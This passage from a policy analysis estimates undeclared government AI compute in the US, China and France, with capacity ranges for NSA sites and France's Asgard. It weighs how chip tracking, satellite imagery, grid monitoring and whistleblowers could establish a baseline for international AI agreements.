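China's two best-known unlisted supercomputers would also add little to a count of AI capacity. Together they reach 2,350 petaflop/s. If running at lower precision makes them between 3.6 times faster, as with LineShine, and 9.2 times faster, as with El Capitan, they amount to between 4,000 and 11,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for chips smuggled into China through 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total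 of about 2 million, which the two supercomputers would raise by about half a percent at most.

### The Wuxi institute and the army

The strongest public evidence linking Chinese supercomputers to the military concerns the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The US Commerce Department stated in 2019 that the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army owns the Wuxi institute, whose mission is to support military modernization. The department also named it as one of three organizations leading China's exascale work, along with Sugon and the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-3.

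The department did not publish its evidence. Such a listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, which is well short of proof. Still, naming the exact owner is much more specific than alleging general military ties, and officials would have had little reason to invent that detail.

The evidence connecting the institute to the Sunway machines is weaker. CDRinfo, a technology news site, wrote only that observers believed the institute had developed the Sunway chips. The 2021 restrictions covered several other organizations with ties to the Sunway name, including Sunway Microelectronics in Chengdu and a Shanghai chip design center also known as Shenwei Micro (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021)). Shenwei is the Chinese form of Sunway. The institute may have designed the chips alone, shared the work or passed it on.

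Neither US rule connects the 56th Research Institute with signals intelligence. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because army ownership was enough to justify the export restrictions, so the department didn't need to describe the institute's work. But the rules don't support the claim that Chinese signals intelligence built the Sunway machines, let alone uses them.

Even a proven connection would not establish who uses the computers. IBM built Harvest for the NSA and sold related machines to many other customers. An institute that belonged to an intelligence service could likewise design a computer for a civilian center, keep a second copy for itself, or do neither. An analyst who counted OceanLight as intelligence capacity because of its designer would include a machine that scientists are known to use and miss any second copy the institute kept.

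LineShine shows how hard it can be to separate civilian, military and commercial computing. The 2021 rule lists the name of its builder, the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as an alias of the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, the public institution where the machine stands. The US government accuses the center of supporting military activities. LineShine could count as public by ownership, partly military by use and, if reports that it received no public funding are correct, private by funding.

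Shenzhen may also have another unlisted machine. Tom's Hardware reported in 2023 that a third Chinese exascale system, apparently from Sugon, had started up at the same center. Sugon had planned to use processors based on an AMD design, whereas LineShine uses processors based on an Arm design, so the two are either different machines or one project that changed its technology completely.

### Chinese records and Chinese customers

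Epoch AI withholds some of what it knows about China from its public list of GPU clusters. According to its documentation, it conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It began doing this after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open. It wants to protect the public sources it relies on and give owners less reason to delete information. Epoch AI may show the full records to researchers it trusts.

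The rounding itself causes limited error. A cluster listed at 10,000 H100-equivalents could have from 9,500 to just under 15,000, while one listed at 90,000 has between 85,000 and 95,000. Some of the errors cancel across many clusters.

The loss of names matters more. The database gives an owner for only 59 percent of its records, and the same share have named users and links to sources. Anonymized Chinese systems probably make up most of the rest. Since 98 percent of records still have a label for public or private ownership, a researcher can add up the Chinese clusters that Epoch AI considers public. But an outsider cannot check the label, tell a university from an army institute, or match an entry to a machine in a news report. A researcher who adds OceanLight or another known machine to the public totals is therefore likely to count it twice.

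Sales figures cover far more chips, but the category "Chinese customers" includes both the government and companies, and most large purchases that outsiders can identify are commercial. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 84,000, at least seven times the combined AI capacity of OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Because Horinger belongs to a company, a count of Chinese state compute should exclude it unless the government has exclusive use of some or all of it.

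Company ownership does not rule out government use. Epoch AI's study of six leading Chinese AI firms lists services for businesses and government among their sources of revenue. Chinese agencies could therefore rent computing from Chinese companies much as American agencies rent it from Amazon. Some people would count every large Chinese company's chips as available to the state, because the government has so much power over companies. That may be a fair measure of what China could use in an emergency, but it is different from a measure of state-held compute. An analyst who counts China's compute this way should also consider what the American government could requisition.

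Customs records also don't show whether a server's final user is an internet company, a university, the army or an intelligence service. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Colossus's hardware cost, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if smugglers charged extra.

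### France's classified AI machine

France has disclosed an unusual amount about its classified military supercomputer. In June 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced plans for Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI but declined to give its capacity, according to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024). Four months later the ministry named the suppliers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecommunications company Orange, and the site, Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *Le ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants se dote de la*, 2024). The machine would have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. France inaugurated it, under the name Asgard, in early September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates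 Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

Outsiders know where Asgard is, who supplied it and what it is for, but they have no chip count, speed or power figure. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes a dense cluster of modern AI chips with a fast network and a lot of storage, a description that would fit nearly any AI supercomputer built that year. The claim that Asgard is the largest in Europe sets no useful minimum for its size, because it covers only classified machines for AI, and the ministry could compare Asgard only with those it knew about.

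Bertrand Rondepierre, who runs the ministry's AI agency, gave a better clue to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. He said that retraining a large language model for defense would take the whole machine if the agency wanted a result in a reasonable time (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025)). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 500 years on one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. The job would take three months on 2,000 H100s and 18 days on 10,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data would take about six weeks on 500 H100s. Rondepierre did not specify a model or a deadline, so the machine could have several hundred chips or several thousand, but his remark makes a cluster on the scale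 of Colossus very unlikely.

The budget also limits how large Asgard could be. France planned to spend about €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030. At $1.15 to the euro and Colossus's hardware cost per H100-equivalent, the entire sum would buy about 66,000 H100-equivalents. But the money also has to pay for staff, software and weapons programs, so Asgard must have cost a small part of the total. Rondepierre told the committee that many of those programs remained outside the agency's control.

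Rondepierre also told the committee that France was not working on the same scale as the United States or China, but that his resources were enough to begin with. He warned that Asgard would be obsolete within a few years. A count of French military compute would therefore need both Asgard's size and an estimate of when it will go out of service.

The ministry has been much more open about older defense computers. A shared center for defense companies at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, runs classified work on 768 AMD processors with a combined speed of about 2 petaflop/s, according to *CCMD*, a page from the French atomic energy commission (CEA). The commission's larger EXA1, at the same site, reaches 35 petaflop/s and is reserved for defense programs (CEA's *Defence computing facilities*). Both use the same kind of general-purpose processor. Even if low-precision arithmetic made them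 four times as fast, they would add fewer than 100 H100-equivalents to a count of AI compute. France has withheld figures for the one classified or military machine that matters for AI.

Asgard is indirectly connected to French intelligence. The military AI agency runs the machine, and Lecornu promised computing time to other government departments and defense firms. The ministry's 2024 announcement names the Direction générale de la sécurité extérieure (DGSE), France's foreign intelligence service, and the atomic energy commission's weapons division as partners in a longer-term plan to develop supercomputers for military AI. The DGSE is evidently interested in such machines and probably has expertise in them, but the announcement gives no information about the computers the service already had.

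In an interview on the ministry's website, Rondepierre said the coming supercomputer would provide a fairly massive capacity at the "secret" level and that "this capability does not currently exist" (French Ministry of the Armed Forces). If he meant the whole ministry, which includes the DGSE, French intelligence had no large classified AI cluster before Asgard. But he was describing his own agency's daily work and may have meant only machines that it could use. An intelligence service might also keep its computers at a higher classification than "secret". His remark is decent evidence that the French armed forces were short of AI computing, but poor evidence about the DGSE.

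### Comparing countries

The evidence for other European agencies consists of the fragments already described about Norway's STEELWINTER, Sweden's 2007 cluster and GCHQ's interest in WindsorBlue. The NSA's Menwith Hill station is in Britain, so its computers would be credited to Britain in a count by location but to the United States in a count by owner.

| Country | Best public evidence | Main gap |
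|---|---|---|
| United States | IT power of two NSA sites, total intelligence budgets | Machines inside, rented capacity |
| China | National chip estimates, speeds of scientific machines | The state's share, any intelligence machines |
| France | Asgard's site, suppliers and purpose | Number of chips |
| Britain | GCHQ's interest in WindsorBlue | Whether it bought the machine |
| Norway | A leaked purchase | Size of the system |
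| Sweden | Speed of a 2007 cluster | Which agency owned it |

A ranking based on this table would put the United States far ahead. It may well be ahead, given its 72 percent of the world's AI compute and its large intelligence budget, but the table would look much the same if it were not. If agencies in two countries each had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and outsiders could document 60 percent of one stock and 5 percent of the other, the first country would appear to have twelve times as much. The error is even worse when someone puts the evidence in a spreadsheet and treats a blank cell as zero, as would happen with Asgard.

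Changes over time are just as easy to misread. The TOP500 showed a sudden leap in June 2026 because LineShine's LINPACK speed is nearly 24 times TaihuLight's, but China had probably had exascale machines for about five years. A state can therefore seem to be racing to build when it becomes more open, or to have stopped buying machines when it stops publishing.

Silence is also weaker evidence of a large or small secret stock of computers than people tend to assume. Suppose a state with a large stock had a 90 percent chance of staying silent, and a state with a small one had an 80 percent chance. Someone who had thought a large stock and a small one equally likely should, after hearing nothing, put the chance of a large one at 53 percent. Nearly all intelligence agencies keep quiet about their computers, whatever they have, so their silence should hardly change anyone's estimate.

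National chip estimates give an upper bound on how much computing power a state that discloses nothing could have. China's share of about 10 percent would come to roughly 4 million H100-equivalents nationwide by September 2026, and companies like Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent need much of that. The Chinese state could have a large hidden stock within that limit, but it could not match the American hyperscalers unless the estimates of Chinese production and smuggling were badly wrong.

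## How large the uncounted capacity may be, and what that does to a baseline

Only the United States has published enough for outsiders to estimate, even roughly, the AI capacity of its intelligence agencies. The estimates range from about 21,000 to about 258,000 H100-equivalents. They are based on the 125 megawatts of IT power in the NSA's halls at Fort Meade and in Utah, since no other American intelligence site has a published figure for IT power.

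### A range for the United States

| Case | Owned halls | Classified cloud | Total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refit | A quarter of the 125 MW runs H100s | Not counted | 21,000 |
| Full refit | All 125 MW runs newer AI chips | Not counted | 158,000 |
| Full refit plus cloud | All 125 MW runs newer AI chips | 100,000 | 258,000 |

In the partial refit, H100s use a quarter of the power, at 1.5 kilowatts each, and storage, ordinary processors and code-breaking machines use the rest. The full refit assumes that the NSA has cleared both halls and filled them with newer chips, at the 0.79 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Nebius site. The cloud figure is what a tenth of Amazon's $50 billion government program would buy at $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The quarter and the tenth are both guesses, because no public document shows how the NSA divides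 its power or how large the classified cloud is. The actual capacity could be below even the 21,000 estimate.

The power each chip needs is a much smaller source of error. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts an H100's share of its server's rated power at 1.28 kilowatts, and that of newer liquid-cooled hardware at about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Those rates would raise the partial refit to 24,000 and the full refit to 189,000, increases of no more than 20 percent. Both results are probably a little high because they leave out equipment outside the servers.

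The table leaves out the $9 billion chip request, which could buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, to avoid counting the same hardware twice. The chips would have to go into the agencies' own halls or a company's, and the largest case already includes both. The table also leaves out some capacity that probably exists. If the San Antonio campus has between 14 and 62 megawatts of computing, it would add 2,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents to the partial refit, or 18,000 to 79,000 to the full one. The table also excludes the NSA's contract with HPE, the older buildings at Fort Meade and any halls that the CIA and other agencies own.

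The share of power that goes to AI chips affects the result most. In the largest case, cutting that share from 100% to 25% removes about 119,000 H100-equivalents. Leaving out the cloud removes 100,000, and assuming H100s instead of newer chips removes 75,000. The cloud could matter more if Amazon put much more than a tenth of its program into classified AI hardware, since each additional tenth adds 100,000.

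The full refit is hard to believe as a description of late 2026. At Colossus's hardware cost, 158,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5.5 billion. The agencies complained in May that they had too few Grace Blackwells to test the latest models, and they would hardly have done so if they had just spent that much on new chips. Their own halls probably hold some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and the classified cloud adds an unknown number. The two larger cases more plausibly describe what the agencies could have in a few years without building another hall of their own.

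In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. One site with 100,000 would raise the partial refit almost sixfold.

The same paper gives a loose worldwide limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the chips that have no listed owner in Epoch AI's data, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That figure is based on judgment rather than calculation, and it is large enough to cover the full refit six times, so it does little to narrow the American range.

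### Why China has no comparable range

A range for China would need a starting point like the 125 megawatts, but outsiders have no power figure, floor area or budget for any Chinese intelligence computing center.

Estimates of smuggled chips don't show how much computing capacity China's intelligence services have. Epoch AI uses indictments and investigative reporting to simulate the total in two ways, one based on how chips leave legitimate supply chains and the other on how many vendors sell them inside China and in what volumes. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other. However, a vendor's sales volume doesn't show whether the chips went to an internet company or an intelligence service. The range for smuggled chips alone, 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is also several times wider than the whole American range.

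An estimate of Chinese intelligence computing based on an assumed share of the country's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents would contain no information beyond the assumed percentage. Assuming 1 percent gives 40,000, and assuming 10 percent gives 400,000. The evidence can't support a comparison between either figure and the American range.

### What an undercount does to a baseline

How much an omission matters depends on the size of the total. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI, so 100,000 uncounted ones would be 0.5 percent of the total. But if a government declared 200,000 and left out another 100,000, its declaration would miss a third of its true stock.

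| Uncounted H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million worldwide | Share of a state's true total, if it declared 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 158,000 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 258,000 | 1.3% | 56% |

A world total based on sales already includes these chips, so it needs no correction. The world percentage also shrinks as sales grow. If sales reached the projected 39 million by September 2026, the same 100,000 chips were by then less than 0.3 percent of the total. The percentage for the state would not change until it bought or declared more chips.

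An error in the opening count also distorts later measurements. Suppose the government with 200,000 declared and 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents promises to cut its stock by a fifth. It retires 40,000 declared chips and reports 160,000, but its true stock has fallen from 300,000 to 260,000, a cut of only 13 percent. If it instead declares the missing 100,000 a year later, its reported stock rises by half even if it has bought no chips. A rival that had honestly declared 250,000 at the start would have appeared to have the larger stock, although its stock was actually smaller.

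Assuming the worst also carries risk. If an analyst adds the full refit's 158,000 to the declared 200,000 but only the partial refit happened, the total is 62 percent too high. The rival might then buy more chips to match hardware that doesn't exist.

### What 100,000 uncounted chips could train

A percentage does not show what the missing chips could do. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In training, chips reach only part of their peak, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 40 percent as an example. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, 100,000 H100s would therefore perform

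100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations.

The H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at the same utilization, would reach 6.8 × 10^26.

Both figures are well above the thresholds in current laws. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a fixed limit. The limit is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

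| Training compute, operations | Days on 100,000 H100s | Days on 21,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25, EU threshold | 3 | 14 |
| 10^26, California threshold | 29 | 140 |
| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4 | 146 | 700 |
| 10^27, highest proposed limits | 290 | 1,400 |

xAI's Grok 4 was the largest training run of known size as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. The 100-day run would reach about two-thirds of that size. Even the chips in the partial refit could pass the European threshold in two weeks, so an omission too small to notice in a world total can still matter for a rule about training.

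An intelligence agency with 100,000 chips would still have far less computing capacity than a leading AI company. OpenAI used about 17 times as much at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The agency could do one large training run, but it would have little capacity left for working out how to do it well.

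The calculation also assumes that all the chips can work together, which normally requires one fast network. In a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and train it for several steps before exchanging what they have learned. Nobody knows precisely how much computing this wastes at the largest scale. Parshall estimated with a simulator that the loss is small unless the groups are numerous and have little memory and slow connections. In that simulation, a run of 10^27 operations within two years takes about 1,300 sites of 16 chips if memory is unlimited, but almost 34,000 if each site has only 1,280 gigabytes. With 128 chips and proportionally more memory per site, the memory limit raises the number only from 174 to 193. Two halls with tens of thousands of chips each should lose very little, so the split between Fort Meade and Utah is not a good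 reason to ignore the capacity there.

### Comparing declarations with sales

A baseline of capacity depends on completeness, meaning that the count includes every relevant chip. Parshall distinguishes this from correctness, meaning that the chips are used as their owner has declared.

The most direct test is to subtract the chips exported, destroyed or declared from the chips produced, and any remainder is uncounted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared.

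Finding 100,000 missing H100-equivalents among 20 million requires an error of less than 0.5 percent. Outsiders' estimates of chip sales can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, so the companies' own records are needed. Good records for a single company can reveal a much smaller discrepancy. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia.

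Inspectors can check that declared chips are where they should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips in a data center with those reported to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Inspectors would also check rack maps, inventory lists and shipping logs. These checks would reveal chips that had left a declared site, but a sample of declared chips cannot include undeclared ones. The proposal also covers only exports, so it would not apply to a chip that Nvidia sold to an agency in Maryland.

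Drawing the sample from the manufacturer's records instead would solve the first problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. If all chips were alike and 100,000 of the roughly 28 million H100-equivalents in the United States were uncounted, about one chip in 280 would be uncounted. A random sample of 840 serial numbers would then have a 95 percent chance of including at least one uncounted chip.

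That sample is encouragingly small, but owners also lose track of chips through bankruptcies, resales and bad paperwork. If 1 percent of chips were untraceable for these innocent reasons, the 840 would include about eight such chips and three from the hidden stock. Inspectors would have to investigate all eleven, and an agency could make its chips look innocent by buying them through a company that later closed. The method would work much better where owners already kept good records.

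### Searching for data centers

The alternative is to look for the buildings in satellite images. The main clue is their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat, usually with large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is conspicuous. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

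In one test of automated detection, an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Four misses are too few to establish a precise detection limit, and none of the sites in the test had been deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites than public researchers can.

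Someone with access to electricity records can detect far smaller clusters. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. They also run day and night, whereas a typical business's average load is about half its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 percent had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month, so 16 H100s on their own meter would stand out.

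Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each branch of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Clusters that draw power through a larger business's meter are harder to find. If the host has to use at least five times as much power as the cluster, about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations within two years would need about 130 such clusters. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit about 2,650 randomly chosen sites a year. Only around fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to hide a cluster of 20,000 H100s.

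Finding one uncounted cluster may be enough for someone enforcing a ban, but for a baseline it shows only that the count is too low. An inspector who finds a cluster of 16 missing chips still has very little idea whether the total is 100 or 100,000.

This method also suits an intelligence agency's computers poorly. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data and enter the sites, and leaves off-grid power and hidden computing inside declared facilities for later research. The NSA's computer halls are in known buildings that are closed to inspectors. If Fort Meade's East Campus used all 180 megawatts from its substation, 36 megawatts of computing could go unnoticed there under the one-fifth rule, enough for about 22,000 H100s. A government could also generate its own power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions placing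 a data center inside a power plant as one way to defeat energy monitoring.

### People and foreign intelligence

An undeclared data center needs people to build and maintain it, and some of them will know about it. Baker and colleagues propose finding such sites through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and spying by other governments. These methods don't depend on the size of the building, and they need no new technology, so they could be used immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work.

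The NSA's Utah center needs up to 200 permanent employees. As a rough illustration, if each of 200 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing a secret cluster each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure in five years would be about 63 percent. But an intelligence agency chooses people who keep secrets and watches them closely. If each person's annual chance were one in ten thousand, the five-year chance would be about 10 percent.

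The record supports both numbers. The WindsorBlue leaks show that people do reveal such machines, but the leaks came late and omitted the number of chips. A baseline needs a figure for a particular date, and an occasional leak is unlikely to supply one.

Foreign intelligence services can work without the other government's consent, and they have helped with nuclear agreements. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries have trouble checking such information, and the service that provides it may have an interest in exaggerating. The NSA could probably improve a count of Chinese AI chips more than any satellite company could, but it would have to reveal something about its methods to convince a skeptic. Its own chips are also among those missing from public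 counts.

### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should follow AI chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and they think a government could hide many such clusters and train one model across them. They also point out that an AI agreement is really about chips. More than 80 percent of data center power went to computing other than AI in 2024, so inspectors who examined every large data center would spend most of their time in irrelevant buildings, some of them running classified networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors who started there would have far fewer sites to watch.

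Parshall's results seem to contradict the first argument, since they imply that even 16 chips can stand out on the grid. The disagreement arises mostly because Scher and Thiergart consider one government hiding computers from another, while Parshall assumes a government searching its own country with its utilities' help. Scher and Thiergart's assumption is the right one for counting intelligence agencies' chips, because the government that controls the grid data also owns the computers.

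Unlike searching, tracking works as well for a site with 100 chips as for one with 100,000, because each chip has its own record. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the relevant sites get smaller. They add that if every new chip were tracked, inspectors would need to search only once, when an agreement began.

Unfortunately, that is when a baseline is taken. Chips sold before tracking started have no such record, and the opening count would consist entirely of these chips. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips would be a challenge, but think inspectors could retrospectively establish the location and owner of many of them. Tracking would therefore be excellent for measuring changes after the baseline but much weaker for measuring the baseline itself.

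The delay leaves many chips without a full record because sales are growing quickly. If the recent rate continues, companies will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and more than 120 million a year later. Even if tracking were complete from January 2027, about 40 percent of the total sold by the end of that year would lack a full record. Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments immediately begin closely tracking AI chips, including resales of H100s.

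Old chips would gradually become a smaller part of the total, and some would break down, but better training methods would make the survivors more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now 100,000 old chips could train a model that would take 900,000 of them today. So an uncounted stock can become more important for what a state can build even as its share of the world's capacity becomes negligible.

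Intelligence agencies pose special problems for tracking chips. They may have bought chips through contractors, in which case sales records would lead only to the contractor. They may also use chips of their own design, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales records. Factory records should include those chips, but an inspector would have to know that a secret order was for AI chips and not for code-breaking hardware, which belongs outside the count.

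### What a complete count would reveal

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. To check another state's AI training, a monitor might need to know how many chips it has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. That information could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilize its computers and "which facilities support national-security work". If a government limits access to protect these secrets, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the government worry more about spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it can extract more from the same data.

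The objection is strongest against monitoring what chips do, and Daley's main example is a rule about training runs. A baseline requires less disclosure. Baker and colleagues consider declaring who owns AI chips less sensitive than declaring how they are used, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A foreign government also would not learn much about American code-breaking from the number of chips alone. Breaking one 1,024-bit prime takes about 3,000 GPU-years, so 100,000 H100s could break about 33 a year, and the obvious response is to use longer keys, which everyone should be using already.

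Locations are more sensitive, and a count without them is hard to check. An agency could declare a single national total and refuse to say where the chips are, but inspectors could not then examine a sample. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover it. They still think governments could verify rules for data centers after several years of work on equipment that protects secrets. Daley is more doubtful. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

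Even if the agencies declared nothing, anyone could work out how many chips they held by subtracting civilian declarations from the American sales total, provided both figures were exact. With 28 million H100-equivalents in the country, a secret stock of 100,000 would become detectable once the combined error fell below about 0.36 percent. Today's estimates are far less accurate than that, so they can't yet reveal the agencies' total. But any improvement in the civilian count narrows the range for the secret one, which gives a government that wants to hide its own chips a reason to keep everyone else's records somewhat imprecise.
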